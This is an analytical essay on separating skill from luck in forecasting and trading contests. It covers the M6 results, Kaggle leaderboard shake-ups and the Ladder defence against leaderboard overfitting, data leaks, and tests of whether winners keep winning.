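The following calculation applies the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) to M6's published figures, assuming that the winner's daily returns were independent and normally distributed.

The highest IR was 32.89 over 238 days, which is a Sharpe ratio of 0.138 per day and 2.1 standard errors above zero. For an entrant chosen in advance, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.02. But in a field of 163 independent entrants with no skill, at least one would do this well in about 94% of contests.

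The best of 163 independent zero-skill scores is on average 2.70 standard deviations above the mean. Staněk reports that entrants' IRs had a standard deviation of 9.43, so the DSR's threshold is

2.70 × 9.43 ≈ 25.4

and the deflated ratio is

DSR ≈ Φ[(32.89 − 25.4) / 15.4] ≈ 0.68

Counting the 15 identical portfolios as one raises the result to 0.69, still far below the usual standard of 0.95. The formula also assumes that the field averages zero, but the actual average was −3.06. Measuring the threshold from that average gives 0.75.

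The observed standard deviation is only one possible estimate of how widely zero-skill scores would spread. Other assumptions give lower results.

| Assumed spread of zero-skill IRs | Standard deviation | Threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed among M6 entrants | 9.4 | 25.4 | 0.68 |
| Equal correlation of 0.41 between entrants | 11.9 | 32.0 | 0.52 |
| Staněk's random portfolios | 13.2 | 35.6 | 0.43 |
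| Independent entrants | 15.4 | 41.6 | 0.29 |

None of these assumptions makes the winner's score significant. The winner may still have had skill, because the 0.95 standard is hard to meet over such a short period. With the observed spread, meeting it requires an IR of about 51, or an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.4. An entrant with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would reach that in only about 9% of contests.

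### Skill in the forecasting track

The forecasting track provides much stronger evidence of skill. Three entrants beat its benchmark in all twelve rounds. If fair coin tosses had decided whether each of the 163 entrants beat the benchmark in each round, the expected number of perfect records would be 163 / 2¹² ≈ 0.04, and three or more would occur in about one contest in 100,000. *FinQBoost*, by miguel-data-sc, reports that the second-placed entrant, one of these three, had an average RPS of 0.15648, compared with the benchmark's 0.16.

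The coin-toss calculation is only a rough guide. Confident guesses nearly always lose to equal probabilities, so most unskilled entrants have less than a 50% chance of winning a round, and a perfect record should be even rarer for them than the calculation suggests. But the rounds are not independent. A forecast based on a lasting difference between assets can win every round for the same reason, so twelve wins may reflect one correct judgment instead of twelve. The entrants may not be independent either, because several could have made the same judgment. Three perfect records would be unremarkable if, for example, the 38 entrants who beat the benchmark over the year each had an 81% chance of beating it in any round.

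One such lasting difference is volatility. de Vilmarest and Werge (2023), in *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting*, explain how they used it to finish fifth in the track. They counted how often different kinds of asset had landed in each fifth of the four-week returns from 2015 to 2020:

| Asset | Best fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
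| Stocks | 28.7% | 18.1% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| ETFs that hold stocks | 10.9% | 24.2% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Volatility ETF | 28.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 62.5% |

A single stock is usually more volatile than a fund that holds many, so it lands more often among both the best and the worst performers. An entrant can use this without knowing which stocks will rise. If stocks continued to land in each fifth at the same frequencies, forecasting those frequencies exactly would improve the RPS for a stock by about 0.0027 over equal probabilities. A symmetric forecast that gave 26.2% to each extreme fifth, 16.6% to the second and the fourth, and 14.4% to the middle would achieve about 0.0019 of that, so roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from volatility alone.

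De Vilmarest and Werge tested an even simpler method on data from the last nine months of 2021. They used each asset's historical frequencies as a fixed forecast, which scored 0.1570. The best entrant in M6 scored 0.1565, so the fixed forecast achieved most of the same improvement over 0.16, although the two scores come from different periods. De Vilmarest and Werge argue that an efficient market does not imply equal probabilities. Market efficiency concerns the return an investor can expect for a given risk, and it allows some assets to be much riskier than others.

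Other leading entrants relied on volatility too. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) describes the eighth-place entry, which averaged each asset's past results with those of its type, stock or ETF, and had an RPS of 0.1573. Peter Cotton, who finished seventh, took volatility estimates from the options market instead of making his own, according to Lokad, a software company that interviewed him. *Worldwide Forecasting Contest Supports Efficient Market Hypothethis* (EIN Presswire, 2023), a press release from Cotton's company, says that his entry contained no forecasting model and was in the top 25% of the field in the trial round and in all four quarters of the contest. Cotton argues that the six entrants who finished ahead of him were probably lucky. His result suggests that entrants could do about as well by using option prices as by building a model, but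 it does not show that those six had no additional skill.

Forecasting volatility well counts as skill under the definition used here, because an entrant who does it will keep beating the benchmark on new data. A benchmark based on historical frequencies or option prices would better test whether entrants knew more than how to forecast volatility.

Most entrants scored worse than the benchmark of equal probabilities, and overconfidence was probably a major reason. Vilar shows that moving a forecast away from its average improves the RPS only if the covariance between the movement and the outcome exceeds half the variance of the movement. Makridakis and colleagues found overconfidence even among the 38 entrants who beat the benchmark. When those entrants gave an outcome a probability above 30%, it happened less often than they predicted.

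Combining entries reduces such errors. The average of all 138 original forecasts beat the forecasting benchmark. The average of the same entrants' portfolios beat the investment benchmark only after Makridakis and colleagues removed about the worst fifth, which nobody could have identified in advance.

It is much less clear whether the forecasting skill extended to direction. In the investment track, Vilar finished 36th and de Vilmarest and Werge finished 42nd, while the benchmark was 48th. Vilar calls the forecasts "largely non-actionable", since knowing that a stock is likely to land at one extreme or the other does not tell an investor whether to buy it. The volatility ETF is a partial exception because it landed in the worst fifth more than twice as often as in the best, but betting against it carries much the same risk as selling insurance against a market crash.

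Makridakis and colleagues are more optimistic about the value of the forecasts. They rebuilt the portfolios of the ten best forecasters, using the submitted forecasts and a model of risk. The average annualized IR rose from 0.23 to 0.87, but the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50. Chance could explain the improvement, because the test covered one year and luck probably affected many of the ten entrants in similar ways. They also rebuilt the portfolios for all submissions. Among the 20% with the most accurate forecasts of direction, the median IR rose from 2.5 to 3.3. However, they chose this group after seeing which forecasts had been right, so the result shows that correct forecasts are profitable but doesn't show that anyone could make them reliably.

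## Comparing public and private leaderboards on Kaggle

Each M6 entrant got one final score per track, but every Kaggle submission gets both a public and a private score. Comparing the two shows how well a good score carries over to new data. Entrants call the change in ranks between the two leaderboards the shake-up. A common measure of it is the average number of places entrants move, divided by the number of entrants.

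Luck alone can produce a large shake-up. Suppose skill accounts for a share w of the variance in both sets of scores, and an entrant's luck on one leaderboard is independent of its luck on the other. With normally distributed scores and a large field, the average move, as a share of the field, is

1/2 − arcsin[(1 + w)/2] / π

| Share of variance due to skill | Average move, share of the field | Average move among 3,700 entrants |
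|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 120 places |
| 90% | 10% | 370 places |
| 50% | 23% | 850 places |
| 8% | 32% | 1,180 places |
| 0% | 33% | 1,230 places |

The 8% row matches the earlier example of a one-year portfolio contest. In that contest, the public ranking would barely predict the private one, even if every entrant had submitted only once.

### Three causes of a shake-up

Sampling noise changes ranks because each leaderboard covers a limited amount of data. Entrants overfit to the public leaderboard when they submit repeatedly and keep whatever raises their public score. The market can also change between the public and private periods, so a pattern that worked in the first may fail in the second.

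A fall by the public leader does not show which of these happened, because an entry can fall even if it has no fault. The leader was probably lucky on the public data, and if skill accounts for half the variance, it will on average keep only half its lead.

Entrants who rise in the rankings tend to credit their own method. *CrunchDAO quant finance competitions*, an entrant's account of contests on another website, describes simple linear models that rose from the top 150 on the training leaderboard to the top 40 on the test leaderboard, and concludes that simplicity and robustness matter most. That may be right, since simple models do overfit less, but luck could also explain the rise. In a field of 4,400 where skill accounts for half the variance, an entrant in 150th place has about a 5% chance of reaching the top 40 by luck, so several entrants would make a similar rise in every contest.

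A host with the full records could look for these differences:

| | Sampling noise | Overfitting | Market change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it affect entrants who submitted once? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the drop from public to private score grow with the number of submissions? | Only through picking the luckiest | Yes | No |
| Do entrants with similar models rise or fall together? | Yes, if they share luck | Not necessarily | Yes |

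A better method is to keep three holdouts. The host shows scores on the first, hides a second from the same months, and takes a third from a later period. Suppose an entrant's forecasts correlate with returns at 0.05 on the first, 0.03 on the second and 0.01 on the third. The drop from 0.05 to 0.03 comes from choosing submissions by their public scores, and the drop from 0.03 to 0.01 is the apparent effect of market change. A block bootstrap would show whether either drop is larger than noise. The first two holdouts need gaps of several days or weeks between them, or they will share the same market shocks. A contest that only divides its holdout by date has no hidden data from the same months as its public scores, so its results mix overfitting with market change.

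### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a public score without any knowledge of the problem. For yes-or-no questions, the steps are:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Here is the attack on a public leaderboard with five questions, each about whether the market went up (U) or down (D) on one day. The entrant never sees the top row.

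| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Correct | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | U | D | D | U | D | – | – |
| Guess 1 | U | D | U | D | D | 3 | Yes |
| Guess 2 | U | U | D | U | U | 3 | Yes |
| Guess 3 | D | D | D | U | U | 3 | Yes |
| Guess 4 | D | U | D | D | D | 2 | No |
| Guess 5 | D | D | U | D | D | 2 | No |
| Majority of guesses 1–3 | U | D | D | U | U | 4 | – |

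No single list of guesses got more than three days right, but the majority vote of the kept lists got four. Each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong on the public leaderboard, and voting combines these small advantages. On the private leaderboard, the vote is still a random guess, so it would be right 50% of the time on average.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public answers and 8,000 private ones. At that size, a vote among 1,000 random submissions would be right on about 61% of the public answers, while the best single submission would be right on less than 53%. The bias grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public answers. The attack works even if the entrant does not know which answers are public and scores are rounded to five decimal places.

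Financial holdouts are especially vulnerable because they contain few independent outcomes. With 250 daily up-or-down questions, 100 submissions are enough for a public score of about 64%. Numerical forecasts scored by correlation are even easier to attack. From each score, the entrant learns how closely the submitted numbers match the hidden returns. After submitting k random lists, the entrant can use regression to combine them into a forecast with an expected public R-squared of about k/n, where n is the number of hidden returns. If the public leaderboard covered 60 monthly returns on one index, 15 submissions would yield a correlation of about 0.5, and about 60 would recover the returns almost exactly.

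Few entrants would do this on purpose, since prizes depend on the private leaderboard. But an entrant who tries many small changes to a model and combines the ones that raised the public score does something similar by accident.

### The Ladder

Kaggle's main defense is to limit how often entrants can submit. Blum and Hardt proposed limiting what they learn from each submission instead. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of 0.01 and a score that measures error, so that lower is better, five submissions might produce this:

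| Submission | Actual public error | Error shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.487 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.47 |

The entrant can't tell that submissions 2 and 4 were slight improvements, so it can't combine such submissions. An attacker could use only the submissions that set a new record, and records soon become rare. Among 1,000 random submissions, about 500 would score better than 50%, but only about seven would set a record, even if no minimum margin were required.

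Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that limit by about 1.3, while under the ordinary system it multiplies the bias from the attack by ten.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so they also designed a version that sets the margin itself. It compares the new submission with the previous best on every example and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They tested this version on the records of a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The rankings hardly changed, and in the top ten of the private leaderboard only sixth and eighth place swapped. Even with 8,400 private examples, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the public leader after a Bonferroni correction.

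The guarantee weakens if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and that halving the permitted error requires eight times as much data. Contest rules usually forbid extra accounts, and Optiver's volatility contest did so too, according to HeroX.

The proofs also assume independent examples, which is a problem for market data. If 6,000 stock returns contain only as much information as 200 independent ones, a margin based on 6,000 is more than five times too small. A wide enough margin would hide many real improvements, since one return forecast is seldom much better than another. The Ladder also cannot help if the market changes after the public period.

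### Overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests

The attack shows how much overfitting is possible, but ordinary entrants seem to overfit little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores agreed closely in most of them.

They studied the 34 contests scored by accuracy in the most detail. In most of these, public and private accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points on average, and public scores were about as likely to be too low as too high. They found more signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, but in the most popular contests the gap was still about 1 point.

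Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, the host had not divided the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they all came from brain recordings of seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the results may be good because entrants who adopt a change only when it clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder voluntarily.

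These findings are weak evidence about markets. Roelofs and colleagues did not study contests in which entrants predict numbers, such as returns, and they deliberately compared scores instead of ranks. When many entrants have nearly equal scores, tiny random differences can move them hundreds of places without any overfitting. Most of the contests also divided their data at random, so market changes could not have caused the gap between public and private scores.

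A random division of market data can also hide overfitting, because stocks that respond to the same news end up in both parts. If a host randomly divides 60 days of returns on 100 stocks, an entrant who learns from repeated submissions that most stocks rose on day 17 will improve on both leaderboards. The public and private scores will agree closely, but both will overstate how well the entrant can predict day 61. The contest with seven people is the most similar case, because thousands of stock returns from a few weeks are also repeated measurements of a few events.

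### The Everesteer tests: random validation days

Tests by Everesteer, a company that runs prediction contests for AI agents, show how large this error can be. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents years of futures data without names or dates. The agents had to rank the contracts by their predicted volatility-adjusted returns over the following 20 days. Four of Anthropic's Claude models each worked from ten prompts, with five runs of each combination.

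Each agent set aside some of its training data to check its own model and reported the resulting score, a rank correlation. Bencsik and colleagues compared that score with the model's score on four later years of data that the agent could not check.

| How the agent chose its validation days | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28 | 26 reported a score more than 0.2 too high |
| In time order | 115 | Median reported score 0.009 too low |

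Typical scores on the later years were about 0.11, so an agent that overestimated its score by 0.2 reported nearly three times the true value.

The overlap between targets explains most of the error. Two 20-day returns that start a day apart have a correlation of about 0.95 if daily returns are independent. If an agent sets aside a random fifth of its days for validation, 96% of those days have at least one immediate neighbor in the training data. A flexible model can then match a validation day to a neighbor with similar inputs and predict the neighbor's return. Under one prompt, which included an instruction to leave a gap between training and validation days, no reported score was more than 0.049 too high.

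On the seven prompts that left the choice of validation more open, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the mistake of using random days for validation in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in 5 and Fable 5.1 in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem and chose another method.

Bencsik and colleagues classified the methods based on the agents' own reports and chose their analyses after seeing the results. Neither limitation is likely to explain such a large difference, and others have reached the same conclusion. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month study of AI trading agents, lists "never random splits" among its research rules.

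### A misleading practice year

The same tests are an unusually clear example of a public score that failed to predict later results for reasons other than overfitting. A practice year fell between the training data and the four test years, and it served as a public leaderboard on Everesteer's platform. Agents in the experiments described above received no scores for that year, so they could not have overfitted to it. Yet 96% of their valid models had negative scores in the practice year, while 98% had positive scores in all four later years.

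In separate experiments on the platform, agents could see their practice scores. Across 361 models, the rank correlation between the practice score and the average later score was −0.62, so choosing the model with the best practice score would have been worse than choosing at random. Eight agents concluded that their models' predictions were backward, reversed them and staked virtual money on the result. Of these 25 stakes, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714. Five of the eight agents reversed their predictions even though the originals had done well on their own validation data.

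The same thing happened when people ran their own agents at an event in New York. In the first round, all five agents that staked reversed models lost between 10% and 34%, and all six that had not reversed theirs gained between 12% and 22%. One agent tested individual features in that round, and the features' results correlated at 0.46 with their results in 25 years of training data and at 0.00 with their results in the practice year.

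The practice year clearly differed from the others, but the cause is uncertain. The relation between features and returns may have changed temporarily, or it may have stayed the same while every model that relied on it had a bad year by chance. A year contains only about twelve separate 20-day periods, which is too few to distinguish a temporary change from shared bad luck. In either case, entrants should not give a year of public scores more weight than 25 years of training data.

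### Leaks in financial contests

A leak gives entrants information about the answers that they would not have when making a real forecast, and the resulting leaderboard scores can look like extraordinary skill.

The investment firm Two Sigma held a Kaggle contest in 2016–2017 in which entrants submitted programs that predicted daily data on financial instruments. According to *Kaggle Talk 3/22/2017* (2017), notes for a talk about the contest, the organizers changed the identification numbers and timestamps partway through so that programs could not refer directly to known data. While a program ran, its only feedback was its score for the previous day. The notes describe this feedback as flawed because it varied greatly with that day's average outcome. If days are independent, a one-day score is about 16 times as noisy as an average over 250 days.

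The trading firm DRW had more trouble with its contest to predict cryptocurrency prices. *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, a forum post by an entrant, reports that the host canceled all submissions after malpractice and released new data. Even with the new data, the top public score was a correlation of about 0.95, from a program that combined earlier submissions. The entrant's best model scored 0.07.

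Combining random guesses could not explain that score, so a leak is much more likely. The data had about 500,000 rows, and by the k/n rule a correlation of 0.95 would require about 450,000 submissions. Even if the rows contained only 5,000 independent outcomes, that correlation would require about 4,500 submissions.

### Hull Tactical: a public score near the maximum

Hull Tactical asked entrants to decide each day how much to invest in the S&P 500, from nothing to twice their capital. The score was a modified Sharpe ratio with penalties, including one for volatility above 120% of the market's. *Hull Tactical*, a listing of the contest, gives a prize fund of $100,000 and a submission deadline of December 15, 2025. A live evaluation followed, and the contest ended in June 2026.

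Before it ended, clist.by, a website that collects contest results, showed an entrant in 407th place with a score of 17.40. Few investment funds sustain a Sharpe ratio above 2, but an entrant who already knew the returns could reach this score. It would stay out of the market on every falling day, and on every rising day invest just enough to earn the same small profit. If a share p of days are rising days, the annualized Sharpe ratio is

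√252 × √[p / (1 − p)]

which is the highest ratio possible without betting against the market. It equals 17.2 if the market rises on 54% of days and 17.5 if it rises on 55%. The entrant in 407th place therefore had almost exactly the score that perfect knowledge would produce. Anyone can look up past S&P 500 returns, so the likeliest explanation is that hundreds of entrants were using the answers.

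Scores further down the leaderboard look more like the results of real forecasts. The entry in 1,454th place scored 1.49, according to clist.by. *S&P 500 Betting with Transformers*, an entrant's description of a neural network, reports a score of 1.40 on the contest's test data, while holding the index scored 1.42. A score near 1.4 may therefore have reflected a good period for the market rather than any ability to predict it.

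Hull Tactical had hoped to learn "within weeks" the best result anyone could achieve. The public leaderboard could not show this, because its top scores mostly measured access to past prices. The live evaluation removed the leak, but six months is a short test. Suppose 1,000 entrants vary their investment at random around 100% of capital, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The correlation between their returns would be about 0.8, yet the best Sharpe ratio after six months would still be about 2 above the field's average.

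### Jane Street: clear skill, uncertain ranks

More than 3,700 teams entered Jane Street's real-time forecasting contest, which ended in July 2025 after a live evaluation. The score was R-squared, measured against a forecast of zero. According to clist.by, the entrants in 460th and 963rd place both scored 0.01, so at least 500 places lay within a range of 0.01 or less.

With enough data, a score of 0.01 can be strong evidence of skill. If a forecast explains 1% of the variance, its score has a standard error of about 0.2/√n over n independent observations. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.002, so the score is five standard errors above the benchmark. Unskilled forecasts of the same size would average −0.01, because random predictions add error.

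The order of the teams is much less certain. If two forecasts each explain 1% of the variance and have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.0009, so noise would often hide a true advantage of 0.001. If the teams' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.002 and both leaderboards had 10,000 independent observations, luck alone would move the average team about 360 places between them.

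Changes in the market may also have mattered. The entrant E. Volkova published a breakdown of the gains from each part of a leading model. Updating the model every day added 0.0080 to the score, more than the 0.0057 added by new features, additional targets and model averaging together. Daily updates also give a model more data, so the gain doesn't measure market change alone. But it suggests that a model fitted once and never updated would have lost accuracy, and a public score from before the live period could not measure that loss.

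### Optiver and G-Research: volatility and returns

Two earlier contests show that scores behave differently when the target is volatility instead of returns. Optiver measured error as a percentage of each stock's actual volatility. clist.by lists an error of 0.22 for both 121st and 1,315th place. About 1,200 places therefore fell within a range of no more than 0.01, and an entrant whose error changed by 0.001 relative to the field would have moved about 120 places on average. Ranks could change greatly even though hundreds of entrants forecast volatility about equally well.

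In G-Research's cryptocurrency contest, the entrant in 16th place had a correlation of only 0.02, according to clist.by, and the one in 1,802nd place had 0.00. Whether 0.02 shows skill depends on how independently the 14 currencies moved. The contest asked for 15-minute returns, and its three months of live data contained about 8,600 separate periods. In a field of 1,802 independent entrants with no skill, luck would produce these scores:

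| Currencies that moved independently | Standard error of the correlation | Expected score in 16th place |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.026 |

If all 14 cryptocurrencies moved independently, a score of 0.02 in 16th place would be good evidence that some of the leaders had skill. The same score would be a little lower than luck alone would produce if they all moved together. G-Research removed the market's overall movement from the returns before scoring them, so independence is the more realistic assumption. The scores alone can't settle whether any of the leaders had skill, but the host could settle it by resampling whole days of the submitted forecasts and outcomes.

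## Repeated performance: do winners win again?

Kaggle's two leaderboards test whether one model's score carries over to new data, and a longer record can test whether an entrant's success does too. Luck mostly should not last from one period to the next, because the surprises that move prices this month are little help in predicting next month's. Skill should last, so if the same entrants keep doing well, that is direct evidence that some of them have it.

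### Splitting a record in half

Suppose an entrant's score in each half of a contest is its skill plus luck, and its luck in one half is independent of its luck in the other. Skill is then all that the two scores have in common, so their correlation across entrants, r, equals the share of the variance in half-contest scores that comes from skill. Luck averages out further over the full contest, so the share there, w, is larger:

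w = 2r / (1 + r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to judge the reliability of exams. Here is a small example in which every score is measured from the field's average:

| Entrant | First half | Second half | Sum | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −1 | +4 | −6 |
| B | +3 | +5 | +8 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| E | −3 | +3 | 0 | +6 |
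| F | −5 | −5 | −10 | 0 |

The products of each entrant's two scores add up to 30. The squared scores add up to 70 in each half, so the correlation is 30/70, or 0.43, and w is 0.60. B won with an average of +4 per half, so the shrunken estimate of B's skill is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

Six entrants are far too few for a real test, because the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.45 if nobody had skill. Even a large contest may have too few. In the earlier example of a one-year portfolio contest, skill accounted for 8% of the variance. The correlation between entrants' results in the two halves of that year would be only 0.04, and the contest would need about 2,200 independent entrants for that to be two standard errors above zero.

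### How records can mislead

Entrants who do badly often quit, which distorts the correlation between periods. If everyone in the bottom half of the first period left, a true correlation of 0.43 would fall to about 0.28 among the remaining entrants, because they differ less from one another. Quitting also means that a departed entrant's record tends to end with a run of bad luck.

Overlapping scoring periods can make performance look more persistent than it is. Two 60-day scores that start 20 days apart share 40 days of market returns, so an unskilled entrant who kept the same bets would have scores with a correlation of about 0.67. The periods must start at least 60 days apart to avoid this overlap.

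A lasting tilt toward one market factor is harder to deal with. If entrants differ only in how much of the stock market they hold, the correlation between two periods is +1 when the market rises in both and −1 when it rises and then falls. Hundreds of entrants then provide only one observation of whether the market's direction repeated. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing the effect of each entrant's market exposure before calculating the correlation, or by repeating the test over many periods.

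Some entrants also run many models, which gives them more chances to rank near the top. In a field of 1,000 unskilled models, an entrant with one model has a 1% chance of a top-ten place in a season, while an entrant with 20 independent models has an 18% chance of at least one. The entrant with 20 models is therefore about 330 times as likely to reach the top ten two seasons in a row. An entrant in *Luck vs Knowledge*, a thread on Numerai's forum, says that an account with many gold medals probably just has high-variance models.

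### A scale from chance to skill

In *Luck and the Law*, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) used a split-half method to compare fantasy sports with other activities. In a fantasy contest, players choose a team of real athletes within a budget and earn points based on how those athletes perform in actual games. FanDuel, which runs such contests, supplied two seasons of data and part of the funding.

For each player, Getty and colleagues calculated the share of contests won in the first half of a season and in the second. Their measure is

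R* = 1 − B / A

where A is the variance of the players' combined results over both halves, and B is the variance of the difference between the halves. Pure luck makes the two variances equal, so R* is zero on average. Pure skill leaves no difference between the halves, so R* is 1. In the six-entrant example, the squared sums add up to 200 and the squared differences to 80, which gives 1 − 80/200 = 0.60, the same answer as before. Getty and colleagues also give more weight to players whose results are less noisy. They rejected the ordinary correlation because it can be perfect even when the gaps between players shrink or grow from one half to the next.

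They found that players were more likely to quit after a string of losses, and corrected for this by deleting everyone's last five games. Skill still mattered, as players who entered most often won 61% of the time, compared with 48% for those who entered least. Real lineups also beat random ones 62% to 95% of the time, depending on the sport and how the researchers generated the random lineups.

R* rises with the length of the record. It reached 0.5 after about 5 games per player in fantasy basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. A contest can therefore move toward the skill end of the scale by lasting longer.

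Getty and colleagues placed only one financial activity on the scale, mutual-fund management. They measured the performance of 44,938 funds relative to the market from 2005 to 2015, and compared the first half of each year with the second. The result was between zero, which they took to be Fama and French's estimate, and about 0.5, from another study. This put the funds between coin flipping and the sports.

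Some of that persistence may have nothing to do with choosing good investments. Even after subtracting the market's return, a cautious fund that held few stocks would have lagged in both halves of any year in which the market rose steadily. High fees also reduce returns in both halves.

Getty and colleagues point out that if a game priced every athlete exactly in line with expected points, choosing a lineup would require no skill and luck would decide the contest. Likewise, the more accurately traders price assets, the less room a financial contest leaves for skill.

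### Last month's winners in M6

Schneider and colleagues tested whether performance persisted in M6 by using a hypothetical investor. Before each round from the second onward, the investor divided the money equally among the ten entrants with the highest returns in the previous round. After 11 rounds, $100 had become $87.46. Choosing the previous round's bottom ten instead would have turned $100 into $106.95.

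Schneider and colleagues interpret this as mean reversion, and conclude that choosing managers by recent performance appears to be "a recipe for underperformance". The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. In a rising month, the top ten will mostly be entrants who bought assets, and the bottom ten will mostly be entrants who bet against them. If the market then falls, the groups swap places without any change in ability. For example, Mashlakov finished near the bottom of one round and first in the next with the same portfolio.

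The average entrant ended the contest with $97.60, so one portfolio finished about $10 below average and the other about $9 above. Opposite bets on the market would produce this near symmetry.

A rough calculation shows that 11 rounds can prove little. Suppose the difference between the two groups' monthly returns has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is plausible if they hold opposite bets. Over 11 months, luck alone would give the total difference a standard deviation of about 17 points. The observed gap of 19.5 points is little more than one such standard deviation from zero.

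The same noise could hide real persistence. If last month's winners truly earned one percentage point a month more than last month's losers, a one-sided 5% test would detect the difference only about 16% of the time.

The three perfect records in M6's forecasting track are better evidence of persistence, though mostly of persistent skill at forecasting volatility.

### Backtests and later results at Quantopian

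Guecioueur (2023) studied traders who built machine-learning strategies on a shared platform and found that their Sharpe ratios on later data differed widely, even among traders who used identical information. Luck also produces a wide spread, so the next question is whether anything known beforehand predicts who will do well.

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a study by employees of the crowdsourced investment platform Quantopian, compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms written by the platform's users with their later performance. A backtest is a simulation on past prices, and each algorithm also had at least six months of later results. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance.

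Luck could account for that figure without any overfitting. Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, every backtest was unbiased and covered five years, and the later record lasted six months. The backtests would then explain only about 1.3% of the variance in later Sharpe ratios. Even the true ratios would explain only 4.3%.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. This is stronger evidence of overfitting, because noise in the later period should raise results as often as it lowers them and so would not cause this pattern.

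Alpha Architect (2018), summarizing research on 215 strategies sold by investment banks, reports an equally clear sign of selection. Only 18 (8.4%) had a Sharpe ratio at least as high in live use as in their backtest. About half would have done so if the backtests had been unbiased and market conditions similar. The live records averaged 4.6 years, much longer than most contests.

At Quantopian, volatility, the largest past loss and the use of hedging predicted later performance better than the backtest's Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variance in later performance among algorithms it was not trained on. A portfolio chosen with this model did significantly better than a portfolio made up of the algorithms with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

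The 17% may overstate how well the method would work in later years. If the new algorithms traded in the same months as those used to build the model, the model could have learned which styles suited those months. Testing it on a later period would show whether what it learned still applied. Quantopian closed in 2020 after weak returns, according to Benzinga's *Numerai Secures Up To $500M Commitment From JPMorgan Asset Management* (2025).

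### Numerai's repeated rounds

Numerai's live contest has run for much longer than M6 did. Its payout formula combines a score for how closely an entrant's predictions match later returns with a score for how much they add to the combined model, a stake-weighted average of entrants' predictions.

Numerai changed the formula for rounds opening on or after November 6, 2026. The new formula multiplies a "neutral" version of the first score by 8 and a neutral version of the second by 32. An entrant with neutral scores of 0.01 and 0.005 would earn 0.08 + 0.16 = 24% of its stake. If "neutral" means that Numerai removes common market tilts, as the name suggests, future rankings should contain less false persistence. Each round takes 60 business days to score, so no round under the new formula had finished by early December.

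Numerai's *Grandmasters & Seasons* explains how the company ranks entrants over a calendar year. An account's score for a round is the average of its models' scores, weighted by the stake on each. If a model with a stake scores 0.01 and one without a stake scores 0.03, the account gets 0.01. Entrants therefore can't run many models and later count only the best, although they can try models without a stake before choosing which to stake on.

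An account needs 20 qualifying rounds to receive a rank, and any round it misses counts as zero. Ranks can therefore persist for reasons unrelated to forecasting. An entrant who averages 0.01 in the rounds they enter but misses half of all rounds gets a season score of 0.005, and people who take part regularly one year will probably do so the next. In a year when most scores are negative, missing rounds would improve an entrant's rank.

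The winners have changed from season to season. In 2022, shatteredx finished first on one score and dd__dd on another, in a field of 820 (Numerai, 2023). BELIXROGNER won in 2024 (Numerai, 2025) and BGUBERFAIN in 2025 (Numerai, 2026).

However, a lack of repeat winners is very weak evidence against skill in a field this large. Even if skill accounted for half the variance in season scores, the winner of one season would win the next only about 5% of the time, because another skilled contestant would usually have better luck.

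A participant's count in the Numerai forum thread *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* covers more entrants. Of the 50 largest stakes, 33 belonged to entrants who ranked below the median. Those 33 controlled 48.7% of the combined model, and the other 17 controlled 14.7%. If each entrant had an independent 50% chance of ranking below the median, 33 or more of the 50 would do so only about 2% of the time.

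This count is only weak evidence that success did not last, because large stakes can come from bought tokens as well as past winnings. The participant himself blamed people with "more money than sense". The count was also taken at a single moment, when many of the largest stakers may have held similar models and had the same bad luck.

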